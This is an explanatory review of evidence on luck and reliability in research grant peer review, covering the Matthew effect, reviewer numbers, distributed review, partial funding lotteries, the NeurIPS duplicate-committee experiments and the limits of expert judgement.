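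Better research, at least by the usual measures, did not explain why the winners received this money. Publications, citations and the h-index (which combines the two) rose gradually with an applicant's rank, but none of them jumped at the funding line. Rank was also related to these measures in the same way before and after the competition, so the Veni reviewers' ranking tracked applicants' past achievements about as well as their later ones.

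Part of the gap arose because fewer of the losers applied for a Vidi. If they had applied as often as the winners, and a quarter of the applicants had still succeeded, about 15% of the losers would have won a Vidi instead of 10%. This difference accounts for just under a third of the gap. The winners who applied also had a higher success rate, 44% compared with 25% for the losers. Bol and colleagues suggest that later reviewers may have treated the first grant as a sign of quality, or that winners had more time and resources to write a good proposal.

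In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (2025), Vincent Traag and colleagues tested how widely this holds, using 109,624 applications to 14 programmes at six funders in Austria, Britain, Canada and Luxembourg. Of the applicants who had won early-career funding, 26% later won a larger or more senior grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who had lost. Most of that gap reflected existing differences between the two groups of applicants. Among applicants closest to the funding cutoff, 20% of winners and 18% of losers later won such a grant, and there was about a 9% probability that the true effect of winning early funding was zero or negative.

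Near the funding line, the effect was much smaller than in the Netherlands. The evidence that it exists across these funders comes more from a statistical model of all the applicants, which estimated each one's underlying quality from review scores and citations. Among applicants of equal estimated quality, 36% of winners and 29% of losers applied again within five years. There was no consistent sign in the model that later reviewers favoured earlier winners, and if anything the estimates pointed slightly the other way.

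The comparison near the funding line seems too weak to justify one public reviewer's description of the paper's evidence for the Matthew effect as "very strong and convincing". The difference in reapplication did hold up under various assumptions at four of the five funders that the researchers analysed separately. The study couldn't follow applicants from one funder to another, so it would overstate how far unsuccessful applicants fell behind if they were more likely than winners to apply elsewhere.

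Another reviewer suggested that a rejection might have this effect because applicants may conclude that the whole agency dislikes their work. They may not realise that the choice of reviewers was partly random and that a new application would probably go to different people.

### Do early setbacks help?

In a well-known American study, junior scientists who narrowly missed a grant seemed to do better later than those who narrowly won one. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 narrow winners of NIH grants with 623 narrow losers. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the losers' papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The losers published about as many papers as the winners, although they had less NIH money.

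The comparison included only people who stayed active in the NIH system, and a near miss raised the chance of leaving it for good by about 13 percentage points. If the weaker losers left, those who stayed would look better even if losing had not helped them. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the winners with the fewest highly cited papers until the same share of each group remained. The losers still did better, so they concluded that the setback itself had probably improved the losers' work.

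An invented example shows why this test can fail. Suppose the winners and the losers each start with 50 strong scientists, 20% of whose papers are highly cited, and 50 weaker ones with a rate of 10%. Winners leave regardless of ability, so 30 of each kind remain and their average rate is 15%. Weaker losers leave more often than strong ones, so 40 strong and 10 weaker scientists remain, with an average of 18%. Removing ten weaker winners makes the groups equal in size but raises the winners' average only to 16%. The losers still appear to do better, even though losing did not improve anyone's work.

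Traag and colleagues found the same pattern as the American study among narrow losers who applied again. But among all applicants near the funding line, including those who didn't reapply, winners and losers were cited about equally. The advantage also disappeared at every funder when they compared applications ten years apart instead of five. One public reviewer read the supplementary results as showing that the whole pattern came from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund.

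Their model of all the applicants was inconclusive. Under its main assumptions, winning a grant raised later citations, but winning lowered them if citations were assumed to track quality more closely. The part of the American finding that holds up is that people who narrowly lose and then apply again tend to be good researchers, not that losing made them better.

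## What can funders do about the part played by chance?

A funder can try to reduce the luck in its decisions by collecting more opinions or better ones. It can also accept some luck and draw lots openly. Adding reviewers has the most predictable effect, but it takes up a lot of their time.

### More reviewers

The table applies the Spearman-Brown formula and the bell-curve model to a funder that supports a fifth of its proposals. It assumes that a single score has a reliability of a third, as with the NSF physicists. The "best fifth" is the fifth of proposals that all eligible reviewers together would rank highest.

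| Reviewers | Reliability of the average | Winners that a new panel would choose again | Winners that belong to the best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .50 | 44% | 57% |
| 3 | .60 | 50% | 62% |
| 6 | .75 | 60% | 71% |
| 12 | .86 | 70% | 78% |

With 100 proposals and 20 grants, going from three reviewers per proposal to six takes 300 more reviews and gives one or two more grants to proposals from the best fifth. Going from six to twelve takes another 600 reviews for a slightly smaller gain. If reviewers agree as little as they did at the American medical school, where the ICC was about .20, it takes six of them to produce an average rating with a reliability of .60, which three physicists would provide.

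Finding more reviewers is harder than paying them. The Swiss National Science Foundation pays its panel members US$275 per assessment, according to Bieri and colleagues. At that price and a success rate of 20%, three more reviews of every proposal would cost about $4,100 for each grant awarded, which is little next to a Dutch Vidi grant of €800,000. But NIH had more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round in September 2026, with three written critiques for each. Doubling that would take another 105,000 critiques, and the agency has already cut the number of applications it discusses in order to keep up.

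Studies differ on the best number of reviewers. Bieri and colleagues cite one that favoured five reviewers and another that favoured panels of about ten. The formula doesn't set a point at which to stop adding reviewers, so the right number depends on how much a funder values a better choice and how many reviewers it can find.

A funder could use fewer extra reviews by getting them only for proposals where they could change the decision. If it got three reviews of all 100 proposals and then three more for only the top 40, under the model it would pick about 19 of the 20 proposals it would have picked with six reviews of each. This would take 120 extra reviews instead of 300. NSF's programme directors did something similar in the 1970s when they asked for more opinions on proposals that had divided the first four reviewers.

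### Fewer reviewers at NSF

NSF has instead cut its minimum from three reviews to two. Its own staff may write one of them, so NSF can fund or reject a proposal with only one outside review. The staff memo behind the change, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), allows this only in "rare circumstances". The public notice that took effect on 8 December 2025, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), omits that condition. McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs* that critics were concerned NSF would become less able to select the best proposals.

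In the table, cutting reviews from three to two lowers a winner's chance of winning again from 50% to 44%. How many proposals this affects depends on how often officers stop at the minimum. In fiscal year 2024, proposals still averaged more than four reviews. But the memo encourages officers to schedule the fewest reviews that will produce two, and they no longer have to justify stopping there. Panel members have also lost the right to request discussion of a proposal an officer has set aside, so a good proposal with two unlucky scores is less likely to be reconsidered.

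The officer in charge of a proposal may write its internal review and also recommends the decision, which gives one official much of the influence that Conlan complained about in 1975. But an officer who reads every proposal in a programme may apply a steadier standard than outsiders who each read a few. NSF has not published a test of either possibility.

Cobb (2026) reports in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* that by February 2026 NSF's staff had fallen to 65% of its level a year earlier, and that the agency had trouble finding reviewers in small or fast-moving fields. NSF planned to revise its conflict-of-interest rules first, which could make more people eligible to review.

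### Training and clearer criteria

If training made individual reviewers more consistent, a funder could get more reliable ratings from the same number of people. Training would have to raise the reliability of a single reviewer's score from .33 to .50 to help as much as doubling the number of reviewers from three to six.

Few results suggest that funders can get reviewers to agree more. Boudreau reviewed 52 published experiments on peer review, most of them outside grant funding, and concluded that interventions often change how reviewers behave but have little effect on their judgements. In a Norwegian trial at the Foundation Dam, reviewers received either an individual report comparing their scoring with their colleagues' or a general report. The individual reports did not bring reviewers' scores closer together, and agreement stayed low in both groups.

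Stafford is more hopeful, guessing that training and instructions could reduce disagreement a lot, because most funders provide little training and their instructions are ambiguous. He may be right about the vaguest instructions, but in Gallo and Schmaling's experiment, reviewers who read a precise description of a risk still disagreed about how many points to take off. A funder could make such scores more consistent by setting a fixed penalty, which would impose one view of how much a risk matters.

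### Applicants as reviewers

Distributed peer review solves the recruitment problem by making applicants review one another's proposals, but it does not remove disagreement among reviewers. Astronomers developed it for allocating telescope time. In a trial at ESO, 167 applicants each reviewed eight proposals that were also going through the usual committees. Physics Today's *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots* reports no significant difference between the two systems in how often reviewers agreed with one another. Carpenter and Corvillón found that at ALMA, too, reviewers' rankings of a single proposal varied widely under both systems.

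The Volkswagen Foundation tried the method on research grants in a programme for new ideas in the humanities and cultural studies. All 140 proposals went through both this method and a panel process. In the first, 323 applicants (many proposals came from teams) each reviewed four or five proposals, producing 1,387 reviews, or about ten per proposal. The foundation ranked the proposals by an average that left out extreme scores. In the panel process, staff cut the proposals to 70, eight panellists assessed those, and the panel discussed 42 (slides by Stafford, 2025).

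The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven. Three were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance, and the foundation funded all 18. The applicants' choices agreed more closely with the earlier stages of the foundation's process. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine of their ten choices were on the staff's shortlist (five expected by chance) and eight reached the panel discussion (three expected by chance).

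The two systems would probably have shared few winners even if both had been looking for the same qualities, though Benson Marshall and colleagues suggest that the winners differed because the systems do different things. *Applicants as reviewers* reports simulating the applicants' ranking 500 times, each time drawing a new set of scores from the existing ones. On average, 5.49 of the ten winners won again. This overstates the stability, because the redrawn scores come from the same reviews that put those ten at the top. With new applicant-reviewers, the bell-curve model predicts that about three or four of the ten would win again, hardly more than the three that the panel also chose.

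Distributed peer review reduced the time each reviewer spent but increased the total. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which ran the evaluation, reports in its announcement *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* that average reviewing time per person fell by about 60%. The Volkswagen Foundation's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* lists this as "less review effort". But the applicants spent 1,763 hours in total, more than six times the panel route's total, which Stafford's slides put at about 279 hours, including the meeting. The work was spread over many more people, and each proposal got much more attention. Reviewing took six weeks instead of 13 or 14.

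Applicants compete with the people they review, so they have a reason to mark rivals down. Stafford writes that the team could not detect any strategic scoring, and some reviewers gave rival proposals the highest possible score. Reviewers also predicted the average score others would give each proposal, and the typical difference between a reviewer's own scores and these predictions was only 0.10 on a nine-point scale. Widespread sabotage should have produced a larger gap, although a few cheats would not have changed the typical figure. Some people interviewed for the evaluation did report gaming, and one successful applicant said "the pettiness is embedded within the process".

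Leaving out extreme scores limits the damage one hostile reviewer can do. A funder can also divide the proposals into two pools and have applicants review only the pool they are not competing in. If each pool has its own budget, this removes the incentive to give competitors low scores, but the method works best when the proposals are similar.

The method also needs applicants who can understand one another's work. Stafford thinks it suits a single field, or a call that asks for proposals that people in other disciplines can understand. In a general competition, the only Egyptologist would have no suitable reviewer. In a trial by UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, the method more than halved review time, and the funder plans to use it more widely.

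### Could enough reviews settle the ranking?

Stafford claims that no number of extra reviewers would have produced a stable ranking in the German trial. That could be strictly true only if all the proposals had the same consensus score. The trial's analysis found differences between proposals, though reports of the trial conflict about their size. *Applicants as reviewers* attributes 8.87% of the variation in scores to differences between proposals and 20.04% to differences between reviewers. Stafford's slides give nearly the reverse, 19.14% for proposals and 9.16% for reviewers. Stafford also makes a weaker claim in the slides, that stability increased with more reviews per proposal but that there was "no optimal number".

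The claim is close to true in practice. Reaching a reliability of .90 would take about 38 reviews per proposal with the larger figure for proposals, and about 92 with the smaller one. Even then, only six or seven of the top ten would keep their places with new reviewers, because the success rate was 7%. Keeping nine of the ten would take more than 400 reviews per proposal even with the larger figure, in a competition that had 323 applicants.

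Funders could also ask for fewer reviews. By the slides' estimate, giving each applicant one fewer proposal to review would cut their work by 20–25% and leave 7.6 reviews per proposal. Reliability would fall from .70 to .64, or from .49 to .42 using the lower estimate. A funder might reasonably accept that loss if it can't get a stable top ten anyway.

### Champions and automated scores

In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) announced that NSF would try "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer champion an exceptional proposal that a panel seeking consensus might reject. The agency will also try distributed review.

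A golden ticket makes the outcome depend more on who happens to read the proposal, since one enthusiastic reviewer is enough to get it funded. That could be worthwhile if enthusiasts spot good work that average scores miss, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. Among projects that AIBS reviewers had scored well enough to be funded, those with divided reviews did no better than others, and Wang's study of grants and rejected conference papers favours funding the runners-up by average score. Neither study tested golden tickets directly. NSF could learn more by recording how each ticketed proposal would have fared without its ticket.

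Software could provide extra opinions at almost no cost. NSF's memo tells officers to make the most of the agency's automated tools, especially those that identify proposals to return without review, and Boudreau considers filtering a promising use of automation. If a program also scored the remaining proposals and always gave the same text the same score, it would remove the luck of the reviewer draw, but this consistency would not show that the scores were valid. If the program undervalued a certain kind of project, every applicant proposing one would be at a disadvantage every time. Running it several times and averaging the results would not correct this, because the runs would share the same error.

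### Partial lotteries

Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, who had found that NIH scores barely distinguished between more and less productive grants near the top, drew a practical conclusion from such results in 2016. They proposed that reviewers should only decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and that a lottery should choose among those. Valdivia builds on their plan and gives several arguments for it:

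- A draw is cheaper than long panel meetings.
- Reviewers' prejudices can't affect the second stage.
- Once a bold proposal has passed the first stage, it has the same chance as a cautious one.
- If the funder publishes the names of all the finalists, universities can give credit to those who were merely unlucky.

The last point matters because narrowly winning a grant can lead to much more funding later, as it did in the Netherlands. The argument about boldness is weaker because a bold proposal must still get past the reviewers before it enters the draw.

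Funders differ in which proposals they put into the draw. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses the basic version for exploratory grants, entering every proposal that reviewers judge good enough. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a draw only near the funding line, for proposals of similar quality that the panel can't separate. In the fellowship round that Bieri and colleagues studied, eight of 134 applications entered the draw and four won. Without a panel meeting, exact ties at the line would have sent 19 or 23 applications into the draw, depending on the number of reviewers. The foundation has also simulated a statistical ranking that identifies proposals too close to the line to separate. In a 2020 fellowship round, only two of five panels had such a group.

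The Volkswagen Foundation gave reviewers a larger role in "Experiment!", a scheme for daring ideas in science and engineering. *To fund or not to fund?* describes how a jury read anonymous proposals, rejected the weak ones and picked its favourites for funding. The remaining good proposals then entered a lottery, through which the foundation hoped to find projects that "otherwise are easily overlooked". According to *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, a summary from DORA, a group that campaigns for better research assessment, the scheme received more than 5,000 applications and awarded 183 grants between 2013 and 2020/21.

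Valdivia proposes a similar exception for outstanding work, with a separate fund for proposals on which a panel quickly agrees. To protect people from repeated bad luck, he would also double a finalist's chances after each loss, if the next proposal is new. Someone with a 20% chance in the first draw would have 40% in the second and 80% in the third. They would lose all three less than 10% of the time, compared with 51% if their chance stayed at 20%. This lowers newcomers' chances, so he suggests limiting the number of returning finalists.

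### What a draw gives up

The main objection to a lottery is that it discards the information in reviewers' scores, which do predict results, though only weakly. How much a funder loses depends on how wide a range of scores the draw covers.

A lottery may also reduce bias. Hulkes, Brophy and Steyn explored this in a 2025 simulation, *Reliability, bias and randomisation in peer review*. According to Stafford, they treated selection as a signal-detection problem in which scores reflect both a proposal's quality and biases against certain applicants.

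The bell-curve model can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose 100 proposals compete for 20 grants, each proposal gets three reviews, and a single score has a reliability of one third. The middle column of the table shows how many of the winners are among the best 20 by consensus. The last column comes from a separate calculation, in which reviewers mark down half of the applicants by half a standard deviation of the average scores, even though these applicants are as good as the others. If treated fairly, they would get ten grants.

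| Rule | Winners from the best 20 | Winners from the underrated half |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the 20 highest averages | 12.5 | 6.6 |
| Fund the top 10, draw 10 from the next 20 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| Draw 20 from the top 50 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Draw 20 from all 100 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

A narrow draw loses about one good choice in 20 and corrects almost none of the bias, because bias has already affected which proposals get near the funding line. A wide draw corrects more of the bias but discards much of what the reviewers knew. In the model without bias, a draw never selects better proposals than the ranking does. It could do so only if the higher-scored proposals in the pool were no better than the lower-scored ones.

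The real difference between proposals near the funding line may be very small, because NIH's scores predicted so little there. The scores were more informative at the very top of the list, which is a good reason to fund the highest-scored proposals outright, as Volkswagen's jury did, and to keep the draw for those near the line.

Stafford makes a different objection. He accepts that luck decides many grants but thinks funders could just as well respond by improving review. He suggests asking reviewers to identify only the proposals that can't work, perhaps the worst 10%, because reviewers might agree more easily on critical flaws than on excellence. UK Research and Innovation is leading a test of a related idea, in which agency staff try to predict which proposals are least likely to succeed. But if a funder has 100 proposals and 20 grants, removing the worst 10 leaves 90, and the funder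 still needs a way to choose among them.

A funder could combine the two approaches by getting extra reviews of the proposals near the funding line and drawing lots only among those it still can't separate. Doubling the number of reviews for the 20 proposals in the narrow draw above would take 60 more reviews.

A draw replaces the luck of getting three sympathetic reviewers with luck that is visible and equal for everyone in the pool. It does not reduce the part played by chance, and people may dislike such visible luck even if it does little harm. At the University of Leeds, where six of 26 eligible applications went into a draw for one award, participants' accounts suggested modest gains in efficiency and in avoiding bias, or at least the impression of it. Participants also raised concerns about fairness, bluntness and quality.

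These early results cover how draws run and how people feel about them. It will take years and many more grants to establish whether projects chosen by lot turn out as well as those chosen by reviewers. A lottery makes this easier to study because the winners and losers in the pool differ only by luck. If the funder keeps the reviewers' scores, it can also check whether the higher-scored winners did better. A draw that includes a wider range of scores comes closer to the test Lindner and Nakamura wanted, in which projects are funded at random from the whole range.

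## What does this evidence say about relying on expert judgement?

If reviewers disagreed about proposals mainly because they have to predict how unfinished research will turn out, experts judging finished work should agree much more often. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has tested this twice by having two committees judge the same completed papers.

### Two committees, the same papers

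In 2014 the conference's programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees. They looked back at the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with five times as many papers. For each duplicated paper, the chairs recruited twice the usual number of reviewers and two area chairs, the senior researchers who lead the discussion of a paper and recommend a decision. They split these people at random between the two copies. Neither committee knew another copy existed.

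| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share expected if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | .55 | .59 |

The correlations are slightly below the .60 to .66 of the 1981 experiment on NSF proposals. Reviewers can clearly disagree this much even when they can see the results, but the fields and the reviewers were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that a finished paper is as hard to judge as a plan. Boudreau argues that finishing a study only removes the doubt about whether the researchers could carry it out. Reviewers seldom repeat the analysis, and they still have to guess whether the findings will hold up and whether anyone will use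 them.

The conference experiments also bear on Harnad's complaint that nobody in 1981 had repeated the official's final decision. At NeurIPS the second committee went through the whole process, including the authors' replies, the discussion and the area chair's recommendation. If area chairs corrected for unlucky draws of reviewers, decisions should have been more consistent than the scores, but they weren't. From a correlation of .59, the bell-curve model predicts that the second committee would accept 51% of the papers the first had accepted, and it actually accepted 49%. NSF's programme officers may be better than area chairs at correcting for unlucky draws.

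Two details slightly affect the 2021 experiment's figures. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and these count as rejected by both committees. The committees disagreed about 26.6% of the remaining papers. Some authors also put more effort into answering the friendlier reviewers. For 50 papers, they replied only on the copy with the higher scores, but only two of those papers were accepted.

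NeurIPS has not published a third experiment of this kind. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores to estimate that two committees at the ICLR conference would disagree 20–25% of the time for the years 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it gave 21.9% rather than the true 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates may be somewhat low.

### Noise in other professions

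Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the term "noise audit" in their book *Noise* (2021). In a noise audit, an organisation has several of its professionals judge the same cases separately and measures how much their answers differ. Beygelzimer and colleagues call the NeurIPS experiment "a type of noise audit".

The book's best-known example is an insurance company whose underwriters each set a premium for the same invented customers. Executives expected any two underwriters' premiums to differ by about 10% of the average of the two. The median difference was 55%, equivalent to premiums of $9,500 and $16,700. For claims adjusters at the same company, it was 43%. These percentages can't be converted into an ICC, which also depends on how much the cases differ, so they don't show whether underwriters are noisier than grant reviewers. They show that managers can employ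 experts for years without noticing how much the choice of expert matters. Normally only one underwriter handles each customer, and only one panel reviews each proposal.

A 1970 study of clinical psychologists shows that noise of this sort makes judgements less accurate. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe how Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using the 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's diagnoses from those scales, then tested both on new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it always produced the same diagnosis from the same test results. It contained no medical knowledge that the clinician lacked, and it reproduced the clinician's biases.

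Funders could not simply do the same for grants. According to Kahneman and Klein, a formula that replaces a judge needs, among other things, a reliable measure of the outcome and a body of similar cases. Funders have plenty of cases but no agreed outcome to measure. Goldberg's result is still a reason to find out how often reviewers would contradict their own earlier scores.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

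Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds. They set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. In their account, intuition is recognition: a situation contains a cue, and the cue brings back something the expert has learned. Skilled intuition therefore needs two things:

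- a regular environment, in which the available cues really do go with particular outcomes
- a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal"

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. They see many infants and soon find out which ones were ill. Some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. People who forecast politics years ahead fail the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed such experts for about 15 years and found that their long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions is real but develops only under such conditions.

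Proposal reviewers get poor feedback, because results take years, reviewers may never hear of them, and rejected proposals usually produce none. It is harder to say whether the environment is regular enough. NIH's scores had some relation to later citations, so useful cues exist, but they are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite an earlier review of professions by James Shanteau, which found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants but poor performance among personnel selectors and college admissions officers, whose jobs look the most like choosing whom to fund.

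The feedback that reviewers do get can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. Funding can confirm a reviewer's judgement in a similar way, because a grant pays for work that produces results. At least in the Dutch competition for early-career researchers, winning a grant also made later grants more likely. A reviewer who supported an applicant who narrowly won will probably see that applicant succeed and feel vindicated.

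These conditions concern intuition, but reviewers also spend hours reading. That helps with the parts of a review that someone can check step by step, such as whether a sample is large enough, but less with combining everything into one score for likely impact. Kahneman and Klein also say that most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. A chemist who has run a hundred similar reactions has had quick feedback on whether such a reaction works, but very little on which projects change a field. A funder might reasonably trust a reviewer's technical objections more than the same reviewer's forecasts of importance.

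A funder can't rely on reviewers to know when their own judgements are accurate. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, partly because people feel confident when the information they have is consistent, even if there is little of it. Kahneman had learned this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew how each one would perform, and still felt this after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

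Beygelzimer and colleagues saw some of the same stubbornness at NeurIPS. They showed chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did the chair concede that the other committee had been right. The chairs who replied may not have been typical, but the two committees can't both have been right 93% of the time unless many of the papers really were borderline.

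### Forecasts that someone can score

Forecasting tournaments supply the feedback that reviewers lack. Participants give a probability for each of many events, such as whether a government will fall before a certain date. The organisers later score every forecast, usually with the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores .04, and someone who gave 40% scores .36. The average of their forecasts, 60%, scores .16, which is better than .20, the average of their scores. Whether or not the event happens, an average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, though it can score worse than the best forecaster. In a tournament that an American intelligence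 research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's team found that some people were consistently better than others and gave their forecasts more weight. It could do this only because it had a record of everyone's scores.

Most questions in forecasting tournaments have an answer within months, so good results in them don't show that anyone can forecast a discovery ten years away. They show how well people can forecast when they learn how wrong their earlier forecasts were. Grant reviewers don't get this feedback, because their scores aren't tied to a date or event, and no later fact could prove that a "7 for impact" was a mistake.

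Conferences have collected a few judgements that can be checked against outcomes. Before the 2014 results came out, members of a public forecasting site predicted how often the two committees would disagree. Their median prediction was around 30%, while Cortes guessed 25% and Lawrence 20%. All three were close to the actual figure of 25.9%. Many researchers were still shocked that half of the accepted papers would have changed, although this was the same result expressed differently.

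Authors did much worse with their own papers. In 2021 the median author gave a 70% chance of acceptance, and the conference accepted about 26%. Predicting 70% for every paper would have given an average Brier score of .39, against .19 for predicting the 26% acceptance rate every time. Yet authors seem to know which of their papers are better. ICML's *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* reports that the papers authors ranked highest in 2023 received, on average, twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked lowest. Authors may also have promoted their favourites harder, which would inflate the difference. Both the probabilities and the rankings could be checked against outcomes because they had been recorded in advance.

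### What disagreement and agreement can prove

The 2021 figures contradict the conclusion some people draw from experiments like these, that experts know nothing. A committee accepted 49% of the papers that the other had accepted but only 15% of those that the other had rejected. If reviewers knew nothing and shared no prejudices, the two figures would have been the same.

The opposite mistake is to treat agreement as proof. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous. The members of either committee would have had good reason to think the case was clear. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. These committees would always agree, but for a bad reason. They add that if a system is going to make errors anyway, it may be better for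 the errors to vary, so that it doesn't reject the same kind of paper every time.

Reviewers can even make worse choices when they agree more. Arbuzov and colleagues took the first ratings of papers at ICLR 2024 and simulated what happens when reviewers move towards one another without learning anything new. They based the size of the changes on real reviewers who had started with the same rating and differed from their colleagues by about as much. The correlation between two reviewers' ratings of a paper rose from .17 to .27, but the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% by the reviewers' underlying consensus fell from 62.8% to 59.6%. Real discussions may lead to better choices than this because they also bring in new information, which the researchers deliberately left out of the simulation.

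Counting opinions is misleading when the judges tend to make the same errors. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight AI models from different families review 1,404 conference submissions. Each model agreed with human reviewers about as well as humans agreed with one another. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Human experts with the same training or favourite method can share errors too, though evidently to a lesser degree.

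A single expert's rating can help separate strong proposals from weak ones, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two good proposals that are close in quality. Among the NSF physicists of 1981, individual ratings typically missed the consensus by 7 points on a scale from 10 to 50. With errors of that size, if the consensus put one proposal 2 points above another and a different reviewer rated each, the two ratings would put the proposals in the right order about 58% of the time. With a 10-point difference, this would rise to about 84%.

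### Is peer review a filter rather than a ranking?

Boudreau similarly argues, from his survey of experiments, that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable submissions than at finely ranking the good ones. The results from Beygelzimer and colleagues, who worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective, provide a test of this claim.

| Share of papers each committee accepts | Accepted papers that the other committee also accepts | Improvement over chance |
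|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 57% | 35% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 49% | 35% |
| 16.0% | 37% | 25% |
| 3.1% (talks and highlighted papers only) | 11% | 8% |

The committees could roughly separate the better third from the rest, but they hardly agreed on the best 3%. Part of that disagreement arose because the chairs also considered things like interest to a wide audience. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) infer from the experiment's results that using average scores alone would have repeated about a quarter of the top choices, rather than the ninth that were actually repeated.

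A smaller experiment at ESA, a European conference on algorithms, gave a similar result. Bast (2018), in *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment*, had two 12-member committees judge all 51 submissions to one part of the conference. Each committee accepted 11 papers, with seven in common. If both had agreed on the best 20 papers and each had then drawn 11 of them by lot, they would have shared about six. Bast concluded that about 40% of the submissions were clear rejections and that very few, if any, were clear acceptances. Of nine papers that one committee considered clear acceptances, the other rejected four.

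Reviewers can filter out weak proposals without any special talent for spotting them, because a coarse cut is easier than a fine one. In the bell-curve model, reviewers make errors of the same size about every proposal, and the model still produces most of the pattern. Suppose two panels' scores correlate at .65 and each panel would fund 20 of 100 proposals. If the funder used one panel only to discard the lower half, it would lose about three of the 20 proposals that the other panel wanted to fund. If it let that panel pick all 20 winners, it would lose nine or ten of them.

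Boudreau's other evidence is weaker than it looks. He writes that reviewers in Pier's experiment reliably identified proposals well below the funding line, but NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications in the experiment. He also cites studies in which editors sent reviewers a manuscript with deliberate errors. In one, only 15 of 203 reviews recommended acceptance, although reviewers had found only a minority of the errors. In another, at the *BMJ*, reviewers mentioned about two of eight errors on average and often recommended rejection. Without reviews of corrected versions, nobody can tell whether the errors led reviewers to recommend rejection. In a third study, researchers submitted a paper already published in *Nature* to 308 biomedical journals, and over 94% rejected it. That is good filtering only if the journals recognised the copy, because any that rejected it on its merits turned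 away work that *Nature* had accepted.

Citations provide some evidence that reviewers judge weak work better than strong work. Among papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of .22 between reviewers' scores and citations seven years later. Among accepted papers it was .05, which was indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that reviewers could identify poor papers well but not good ones. But accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, and the bell-curve model suggests that this alone would have cut a correlation of .22 to about .15, which is just within the margin of error around .05. Cortes and Lawrence could trace only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and one of those 680 had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

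Boudreau's practical advice is sound even if reviewers are not especially good at recognising bad work, because a funder can rely on them much more for a rough sorting than for an exact order. But "unacceptable" has to mean clearly unacceptable, since about a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other venues, many of them leading ones. A funder that supports one proposal in five rejects many that its reviewers thought were good, and those rejections depend on the exact order rather than the rough sorting.

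### Rules for using expert judgement

The easiest improvement is to collect each expert's judgement in writing before a discussion can make their errors alike. If the organisation keeps these scores, it can see later what the discussion changed. Klein's "premortem" applies the same idea to the reasons behind a judgement. Members of a project team imagine that their plan has failed disastrously, and each spends two minutes writing down why before they share their reasons in turn. The exercise is meant to bring out doubts that people would otherwise keep to themselves once a group has begun to favour a plan.

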